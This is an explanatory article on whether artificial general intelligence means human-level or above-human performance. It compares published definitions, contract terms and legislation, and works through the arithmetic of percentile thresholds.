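# Does artificial general intelligence require above-human performance, or only human-level performance?

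## What is AGI, and what choices set its threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as writing, calculating, planning and learning new things, at or above some human standard. The word "general" distinguishes AGI from systems that do only one thing, such as chess engines and route finders. Most people who use the term would accept this definition, but they disagree about the human standard. A machine that keeps accounts as well as the average adult is not good enough for a firm that needs an accountant, and a machine as good as the average accountant is still worse than the best ones. A definition's threshold is the level of performance a system must reach to count as AGI, and its comparison group is the people whose performance sets that level.

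### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that fully automated weapons production would upset the balance between military powers, and he used AGI to mean the software that could run it. He defined it as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used almost anywhere in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The term therefore originally covered both human-level and above-human systems.

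The AI researcher Shane Legg came up with the same name a few years later, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the other options less. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI", and philosophers had given it another meaning, to do with whether a machine really has a mind. Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to about 2002 and the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 and 2007.

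The book's own description of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, required a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve new problems that it knew nothing about at its creation. It didn't compare the system with people. Under another early description, an AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) trace this description to Legg and Goertzel and point out that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

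Goertzel himself still calls the human level "an arbitrary point", George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Musser also writes that the term's meaning has drifted, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people now use AGI to mean something far above human level. Agüera y Arcas would separate breadth of ability from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the technology behind chatbots) were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything in words.

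### Some terms

If we rank a hundred accountants from worst to best, the median is the level that half of them reach or exceed, and a system at the 95th percentile does better than 95 of them. A percentile gives only rank. A small improvement could move a system from the middle of the ranking to the top if the accountants are all about equally good, but it would barely change the system's rank if they vary a great deal.

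Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI far above human level across nearly all tasks. The idea is older than the term AGI. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Morris and colleagues similarly require a system to outperform 100% of humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar by comparing the machine with large organisations of people. A system could beat every living chemist at chemistry and still get less done than a drug company.

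An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a computer. A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run at once, each using its share of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. People can't be copied. Gubrud noted in 1997 that a machine could be duplicated "without a 20-year educational process", and he concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. His argument makes it hard to draw a clear line between human-level and above-human AI, because a thousand copies of an average worker can do things that no single worker can.

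### One system, many verdicts

A hypothetical system called Clerk writes better than 95% of adults, does accounts exactly as well as the median accountant, and plans a week's work better than only 30% of people.

Under one definition that sounds reasonable, an AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median person who does that kind of task, with the same time and tools. Clerk exceeds that level on writing, just reaches it on accounts and falls short on planning. If those three tasks are the whole test, Clerk passes two of the three, which is most of them, so it is an AGI. Changing any of the choices in this definition can change that answer, even if Clerk stays the same.

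The threshold depends on **which tasks count**. Suppose the tester adds two tasks that rely on planning, running an office calendar and organising a conference, and Clerk does badly at both. It now passes two out of five and is no longer an AGI. Definitions differ considerably on which tasks to include. Some cover only cognitive tasks, while others cover all economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new tasks but leave out physical ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats human-level AI and economically valuable AI as separate concepts.

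The choice also gives power to whoever makes it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming AGI usually picks the set. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) go further, arguing that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the companies trying to build it. Clerk's maker, for example, would prefer the three-task test. A biased choice of tasks is a reason to examine the list closely, but it doesn't make the scores false.

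The threshold also depends on **how many domains** a system must handle. If the definition requires all of them rather than most, Clerk fails because of planning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale of generality whose fourth level requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains and whose fifth requires success across all of them. A system like Clerk could reach the fourth level and get no further. Morris and colleagues decline to name a required percentage. They sensibly expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent.

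A third possibility is to average performance across tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) writes the claim that a system is an AGI as a formula with four variables: the set of tasks, how often each comes up, how performance is scored, and the resource budget. He argues that if any of these is left unspecified, the claim is undefined, neither true nor false. He gives two ways to combine the scores. One is the average over tasks, weighted by how often they come up, and the other is the score that the system reaches on all but a stated share of tasks.

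Clerk shows how much these choices matter. Its percentiles can serve as rough scores. If the three tasks come up equally often, Clerk averages (95 + 50 + 30) / 3, or about 58, which is above the median mark of 50. By the second method, it scores 50 if it may fail one task in three, and 30 if the allowed share is smaller. The average also depends on how often planning comes up. If writing and accounts split the rest of the work equally, Clerk averages 50.4 and passes when planning makes up 52% of the work, but averages 49.6 and fails at 54%. Majumdar proves more generally that a tiny shift in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict of AGI.

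The threshold depends on which people the system is compared with. Clerk matches the median accountant. It would presumably fall below the median for accountants with twenty years' experience, leaving writing as the only skill it passes on. It would rank near the top among all adults, most of whom have never balanced a ledger. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so English writing is measured against people fluent in English.

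The word "human" alone doesn't pick out a fixed level of performance, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Majumdar concludes that the comparison is hopeless, but a specified sample of people taking a specified test does set a level, and Burnell and colleagues want to collect such results. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects instead that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way. If so, it is still worth knowing whether a machine matches people, because that would show it is as broad as they are.

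**At what level.** If the bar rises from the median to the 90th percentile, Clerk passes only the writing task. The choice of percentile gets most of the attention, but it means little without the comparison group. The median accountant is better at accounts than well over 90% of all adults, so the 90th percentile of all adults can be a lower bar than the median professional. If the group is all adults, Clerk passes two of the three tasks even at the 90th percentile and counts as an AGI again.

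The threshold also depends on the conditions under which people and machines are compared. If the accountants were tested without their usual software, the median accountant might well outperform Clerk once they had it back. Morris and colleagues raise the same issue with self-driving cars, which are more usefully compared with drivers who have modern safety aids, because that is how people now drive. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and tools. They also want response speed measured, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

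Even the software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With a threshold anywhere between those scores, the same model would have failed in the first set-up and passed in the second.

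If a definition of AGI includes a cost condition, a system can come to meet it without getting any better. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If an AI system needs $4,000 of compute to prepare a set of accounts that an accountant prepares for $1,000, it fails a requirement to cost no more than a person. At that rate, the same work would cost $1,000 of compute after one year and $250 after two.

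Another choice is whether to count how much training a system needs. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If Clerk needed millions of worked examples to reach a level that a trainee reaches after a few hundred, it would score poorly on this measure even if their ledgers were identical. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet.

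The last choice is whether an AGI must be able to work autonomously. Clerk keeps books competently and writes unusually good letters when a manager plans its week, but left alone it does things in the wrong order and misses deadlines. A definition that requires unsupervised work would exclude it, and OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues prefer to rate autonomy on a separate scale, because the people who deploy a capable system decide how much freedom to give it. They also hold that the ability to do a task should count whether or not anyone has put the system to work. On their view, a law that stopped firms from using Clerk for accounts would not affect whether it is an AGI.

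### Why the threshold matters

Two forecasters can agree on what machines will be able to do each year and still give different dates for AGI, because they set different thresholds. One may mean a system that does most jobs as well as a typical person. The other may use the definition in *AGI*, a short primer from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. That definition requires automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. Clerk's successors might meet the lower standard years before the higher one, so a forecast date is close to useless without its threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications.

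The definition of AGI already affects business deals. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft made a deal that depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*. METR lists $100 billion in profits as one definition in use. Under that definition, Clerk would count as AGI if it made enough money, however well or badly it planned. Similarly, if a legislature put special duties on the developers of AGI but left the term vague, Clerk's maker could argue in good faith that the duties did not apply to it.

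When the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he gave no definition, as AGI Society noted. An accountant who hears that claim needs to know what kind of machine he meant. If it is Clerk, half the profession is at least as good at the job, somebody still has to plan the week, and the worry is how cheaply an employer can run another copy. If it is a machine better than 99% of specialists at nearly everything, including planning, then retraining for a neighbouring office job is probably poor advice, and a government that has budgeted for a few bad years in bookkeeping has prepared for a much smaller disruption.

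## Where do the main definitions set the threshold?

Published definitions of AGI vary widely. The chatbots of 2023 already met the loosest. One of the strictest requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than the people now paid to do it, and definitions of superintelligence require even more. Most of the definitions people argue about set the threshold somewhere between the performance of an ordinary educated adult and that of a very good professional.

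The "levels of AGI" scale from Morris and colleagues is the easiest ruler to hold against the rest. They rate generality and performance separately. A narrow system does one clearly bounded task or group of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels:

- Level 0, No AI: ordinary software, such as a calculator.
- Level 1, Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
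- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone.

Narrow systems reached Level 5, the top of this scale, years ago. Morris and colleagues put the chess program Stockfish there, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In September 2023, the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI and placed no general system at a higher level.

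A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at a few, though how few is unclear. Morris and colleagues expect a very high pass mark, but they also write that passing "the majority" of a good benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. Elsewhere they write that a tester can show a system isn't an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Clerk, the bookkeeping system that plans badly, would pass two tasks out of three but could still be ruled out this way, because most people can plan a week.

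"Levels of AGI" also places older definitions on its scale. It suggests that most of them, including Legg's early description of AGI, probably fit best at Competent, the 50th percentile. OpenAI's definition fits better at Exceptional, the 99th percentile.

### Up to the educated adult

The lowest threshold comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because of their breadth. Those models could discuss almost any topic, attempt many kinds of tasks in many languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues classify these models as Emerging AGI. They object that a model that can do maths but isn't reliably right doesn't yet perform well enough.

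Other early proposals do compare machines with people but don't specify which people. In Alan Turing's imitation game (1950), a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, so the standard depends on the person chosen. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2015 of AI that can "learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", which specifies the range of tasks but not how well the AI must perform them.

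Gary Marcus's definition requires resourcefulness and reliability at or beyond the human level. In 2022 he proposed five tasks to test for this: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Nearly every adult can follow a film, but hardly anyone, including professional programmers, writes 10,000 lines without a bug. A machine that passed all five would outperform almost every individual person, even though the definition sounds as if it requires only human-level performance.

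Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system with "roughly median human-level intelligence" on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but the two standards differ because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill. Suppose 20 adults in every 1,000 can program. The median adult can't program, so a machine that can't program would match that person. The median programmer is better than the 980 non-programmers and 10 of the other programmers, so Competent performance at programming would mean the 99th percentile of all adults. The two standards are nearly identical for skills that nearly all adults have, such as reading a bus timetable.

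Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the definitions don't come from rival camps. They also co-wrote the framework by Burnell and colleagues, which uses another comparison group, the sample of adults who finished upper secondary school.

Burnell and colleagues would test the system and the sample on the same tasks, covering ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The system gets a percentile for each faculty, and these percentiles make up its profile.

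They say that a system below the sample's median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many real-world settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything, but they would still want to examine it further, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. When they published in March 2026, nobody could draw a complete profile of a system, because good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were still largely missing.

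Few people score above the median on all ten faculties. Half the sample beats the median on memory and half beats it on reasoning, but fewer people beat it on both. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. So a machine that just beats the median on every faculty is better rounded than the great majority of people.

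*A Definition of AGI* also requires ten abilities, but compares the machine with a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors require an AGI to be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as such a person. They took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

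GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for on-the-spot reasoning and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points between the two models. Both models are well out of date, but as of August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for them.

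No ability can earn more than 10 points, so a model that stores no new memories can't score above 90%, however good it is at maths or anything else. A model must therefore pass on every ability to reach the AGI threshold, even though the score resembles an average.

That puts the threshold above the typical member of its own comparison group. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they test what well-educated people often know and can do, not the combined knowledge of all of them. Some of the sample questions are easy, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Others cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. The median graduate is unlikely to get full marks on all of that plus calculus, rhythm and reaction time.

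This definition is explicitly of "human-level" AI, not "economy-level" AI. Its tests leave out specialised know-how with economic value, so a system could score 100% and still not know how to do anyone's job. The score is not meant as a direct prediction of automation.

### The worker and the expert

In a 2022 interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI the equivalent of a "median human" whom you could hire as a co-worker. This co-worker would work remotely, at a computer, and could learn to be a doctor or a very competent programmer. The median person is neither, so Altman's threshold is what an average person could do with training, which is much higher than what an average person can already do.

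OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, has a definition that sounds stricter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" rules out a machine that merely equals people, but the wording doesn't specify which people. The threshold is only a little above Competent if "humans" means the typical worker in each job, but close to the top of the scale if it means anyone an employer could find. Morris and colleagues chose a high reading when they matched the charter with Exceptional AGI, while Altman's comparison to a co-worker suggests a lower one.

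The range of tasks isn't settled either. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a strict reading of OpenAI's definition would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value.

A less obvious problem is that automation changes which work is valuable. Suppose an economy spends $100 billion a year on work, including $60 billion on tasks that a new AI system does better than people. The system outperforms people at most of the valuable work, so it counts as an AGI. Firms adopt it, and the price of those tasks falls by 90%. If customers buy the same amount as before, they now spend $6 billion on those tasks and $40 billion on everything else. The system now outperforms people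 at only 13% of the valuable work, measured by spending, so it no longer counts as an AGI, even though it performs as well as before.

If the lower price instead leads customers to buy 20 times as much, spending on the automated tasks rises to $120 billion, or 75% of the new total. Whether the machine counts as AGI then depends on how much more people buy when the price falls, which has nothing to do with the machine's intelligence.

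Most American workers in 1800 worked on the land, so machines that outperformed people at the farm work of that time would have covered a large part of all valuable work, even though nobody considers a combine harvester generally intelligent. Farm work is now a small part of the economy, so the same machines would cover little of today's valuable work.

The obvious fix is to freeze the list of jobs and their values at some date. Genewein and colleagues similarly fix the human baseline by tying AGI to the median performance of "today's humans", because they note that a threshold relative to humans keeps moving as technology and education make people more capable. The charter's definition doesn't include a date, but someone using it could specify "most of the work that was economically valuable in 2018".

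Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. He called the target "artificial capable intelligence", and Morris and colleagues match it with Competent AGI. That rating seems low, because the median skilled adult does not make a tenfold return in a few months, and neither do most professional investors.

In 2023, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage or look up facts better than most experts can in a minute. A one-hour AGI would have to do things like sitting exams and giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects or write large pieces of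 software.

Many arguments about whether a model is AGI are easier to settle when the definition specifies how long the tasks take. A system might beat most tax lawyers at any question they could answer in an hour but be useless on a case that lasts a year. METR's primer also sets a time scale, requiring expert-level work on projects that take months. Ngo's threshold is "most experts", which puts it just above the median expert. That is close to Competent if an expert is anyone who does the work for a living, but much higher if only leading specialists count.

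Surveys of AI researchers use an even stricter standard. Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the best-known series, ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A related question about the "full automation of labour" applies the same standard to whole occupations.

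The definition of HLMI is much stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter because it covers "every" task. Machines that outperform everyone at 99% of tasks but can't do the last 1% would easily count as AGI under the charter, but not as HLMI.

### Better than anyone

Morris and colleagues place superintelligence at Level 5. Such a system would outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, and it might also do things no human can do. Their speculative examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

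Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts, not only individuals. They compare it with a group of roughly tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better than such a group on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise the experts could in principle win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

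They also considered a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system is superintelligent when it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet if people with AI tools keep improving the results for a long time.

The definitions disagree about a machine that is as good as a human expert, but no better, across a broad set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues say this would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. No human has that range of expertise, since nobody is a good tax lawyer, heart surgeon and bridge engineer all at once. Morris and colleagues would class the same machine as an Expert AGI, two levels below superintelligence.

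Ngo also extends his scheme to groups by comparing the machine with a number of experts who work together for time t. He has suggested that a superintelligence is roughly a system that could outdo all eight billion people working together for a year.

In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does not depend on human performance. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues use it as theoretical background. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a mathematical ideal that real computers can only approximate. On this scale the human level is one region of a continuum, which supports Goertzel's complaint that it is an arbitrary point. The score cannot be used to decide whether a particular product is an AGI, because nobody can test a product on every computable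 task.

The table lists the main thresholds roughly from lowest to highest. The order in the middle is debatable, since a definition can require a lower level of performance but across a wider range of tasks.

| Definition | Comparison group | Level | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | None stated | None stated | A wide range |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | Today's humans | About the median | Most cognitive tasks |
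| Burnell and colleagues, middle example | Adults with upper secondary education | Above the median | All ten faculties |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Match or exceed | All ten abilities |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Adults with the skill | 50th percentile | Most cognitive tasks |
| Altman's co-worker | The median human, after training | Match | Remote computer work |
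| Ngo's t-AGI | Experts given time t | Beat most of them | Most cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Outperform | Most economically valuable work |
| HLMI | Human workers | Better and cheaper | Every task |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Everyone | Beat 100% | A wide range |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Very large groups of experts | Outperform | Virtually all |

### Contracts and laws

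Meeting most of these definitions has no automatic consequences. For years the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was an exception, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The public definition of AGI at the time was the one in OpenAI's charter, which gave very little guidance for a contract with billions of dollars at stake.

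In December 2024, The Information reported a more concrete test, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. That was about $100 billion, according to the passage Willison quotes.

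The profit threshold includes no comparison group or list of tasks. A system might therefore pass by selling advertisements superbly, even if it could do nothing else. It might also fail despite matching every expert alive, if competitors drove its price down to cost. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term. The figure is what the early investors were due, so the test would have protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could pay. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, and the companies could have argued for a long time about how to prove that ability.

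OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI in October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel was a sensible addition because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

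Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI had apparently dropped the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its end. This reading is reasonable because the payments and the licence now run to fixed dates, so neither company needs to know whether a machine is an AGI.

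In December 2025, the US Congress used the term AGI in the annual defence act without defining it. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials, whose work includes planning for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The definitions subsection, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

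Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supplies the missing definition. It takes the term to commonly mean highly advanced AI that could automate most job functions that require human thinking today. The word "today" would at least keep the threshold from drifting as the one in OpenAI's charter does. But this is only Lawfare's interpretation, and the committee can choose any threshold for the report it must send Congress by 31 January 2027.

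Two bills define superintelligence, and both set the threshold surprisingly low. The earlier one, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines it as an AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to alter itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. Matching people at most tasks is roughly what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. The bill distinguishes superintelligence from that level by autonomy and self-modification, and a machine could have both without being more intelligent than a person.

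The bill's duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not it meets that definition. Developers who don't take part in a federal testing programme face fines of at least $1 million a day. A company can count operations much more easily than it can establish whether its model matches "human cognitive performance", especially as the bill doesn't specify whose performance that is.

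Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It separately covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the first part as a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability.

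A company could lawfully build a machine exactly as capable as a person under "exceed", but not under "match or exceed", and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The median-level AGI that Genewein and colleagues describe would almost certainly be a banned superintelligence under the summary's wording. "A broad range" is also looser than "most", so a prosecutor might try to apply it to models already on sale. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

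On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term therefore covers even ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order directs federal agencies to use the new name but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition.

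## Should the threshold be the ordinary person or the best performer?

A legislature can set the threshold wherever it likes, but people who argue about what AGI ought to mean have to give reasons. Defenders of a lower threshold argue from what ordinary people are like, while defenders of a higher one argue from the effects the machines would have on the world.

### Are ordinary people general intelligences?

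The case for the lower threshold goes like this:

1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
2. If a definition of general intelligence leaves out things that plainly have it, the definition is wrong.
3. Many definitions of AGI require things that ordinary people can't do.
4. So those definitions are wrong, and the threshold should be no higher than an ordinary person.

Downes (2025) responds to a definition of AGI that requires Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries by asking what we would require of students before deciding that they have general intelligence. No school requires students to produce work at that level.

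Four academics at the University of California San Diego make a similar argument in *Nature*. According to the university's Erika Johnson, they hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, and that people who think it does often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. They say today's language models can already hold a conversation and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. They also argue that a machine doesn't have to make revolutionary scientific discoveries to count as generally intelligent, since hardly any people make them.

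*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, so researchers are wrong to treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and others, supports this with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen would lose to programs that aren't particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. On this view, we feel general because we don't notice the tasks we can't do.

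Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general like a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

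People can do only a sliver of all possible tasks, but no machine will be able to do them all either. Majumdar points out that a broad enough set of tasks includes problems no program can solve, such as working out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. If "general" requires that much breadth, nothing will ever be generally intelligent and the word is useless. In its everyday sense, which is enough for this argument, the word describes something people have and other animals mostly lack. In an example from *General intelligence*, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside. People also fly aeroplanes and fill in tax returns, though they didn't evolve to do either.

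The claim that many definitions require too much depends on what "humans can do" means. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. Nearly all humans can follow a story, but only a handful can compose great symphonies. Plenty of people come close to meeting Hassabis's description if it covers only what nearly everyone can do, but nobody has ever met it if it covers everything any human can do, including Einstein's physics, Beethoven's music and Carlsen's chess. People switch between these readings without noticing when they call AGI a "human-level" milestone and then say it's a long way off because machines can't yet do what only geniuses do.

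### How many people are above the median at everything?

Even a standard that sounds average would exclude most people. For example, most people would fail a hypothetical test that covered ten abilities, as the one in *A Definition of AGI* does, and required an above-median score on every one.

If the abilities were unrelated, 1 person in 1,024 would pass, as with Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. If the scores jointly followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, 1 in 11 would pass.

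To see why, measure each score so that the median is 0, and write it as

score = (S + U) / √2

Each person has one S, which is part of all ten of their scores, and ten U's, each of which is part of only one ability's score. All eleven numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve. S accounts for half of the variation in every score and is the only thing any two of a person's scores have in common, so the correlation between them is 0.5.

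A person is above the median on an ability when S + U is greater than 0, that is, when U is greater than −S. They pass the whole test when all ten U's are greater than −S. The bell curve is symmetric, so −S is another draw from it. They therefore pass when −S is the smallest of eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of passing is 1 in 11.

The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the correlations between mental tests, so S doesn't have to be a real thing in anybody's head. Psychologists have long argued about whether a single general factor causes those correlations, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) recounts a common objection that they could have many other causes.

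If the bar is the median on each of n abilities, one person in n + 1 passes, so a longer list makes a harder test. With 99 abilities, one person in a hundred passes. If the bar rises to the 90th percentile on all ten abilities, about one person in 620 passes. These figures assume the same correlation between every pair of abilities. Real correlations vary, so the exact figures don't matter much. But whatever the correlations, at most half of people can pass at the median, because half fail on any single ability.

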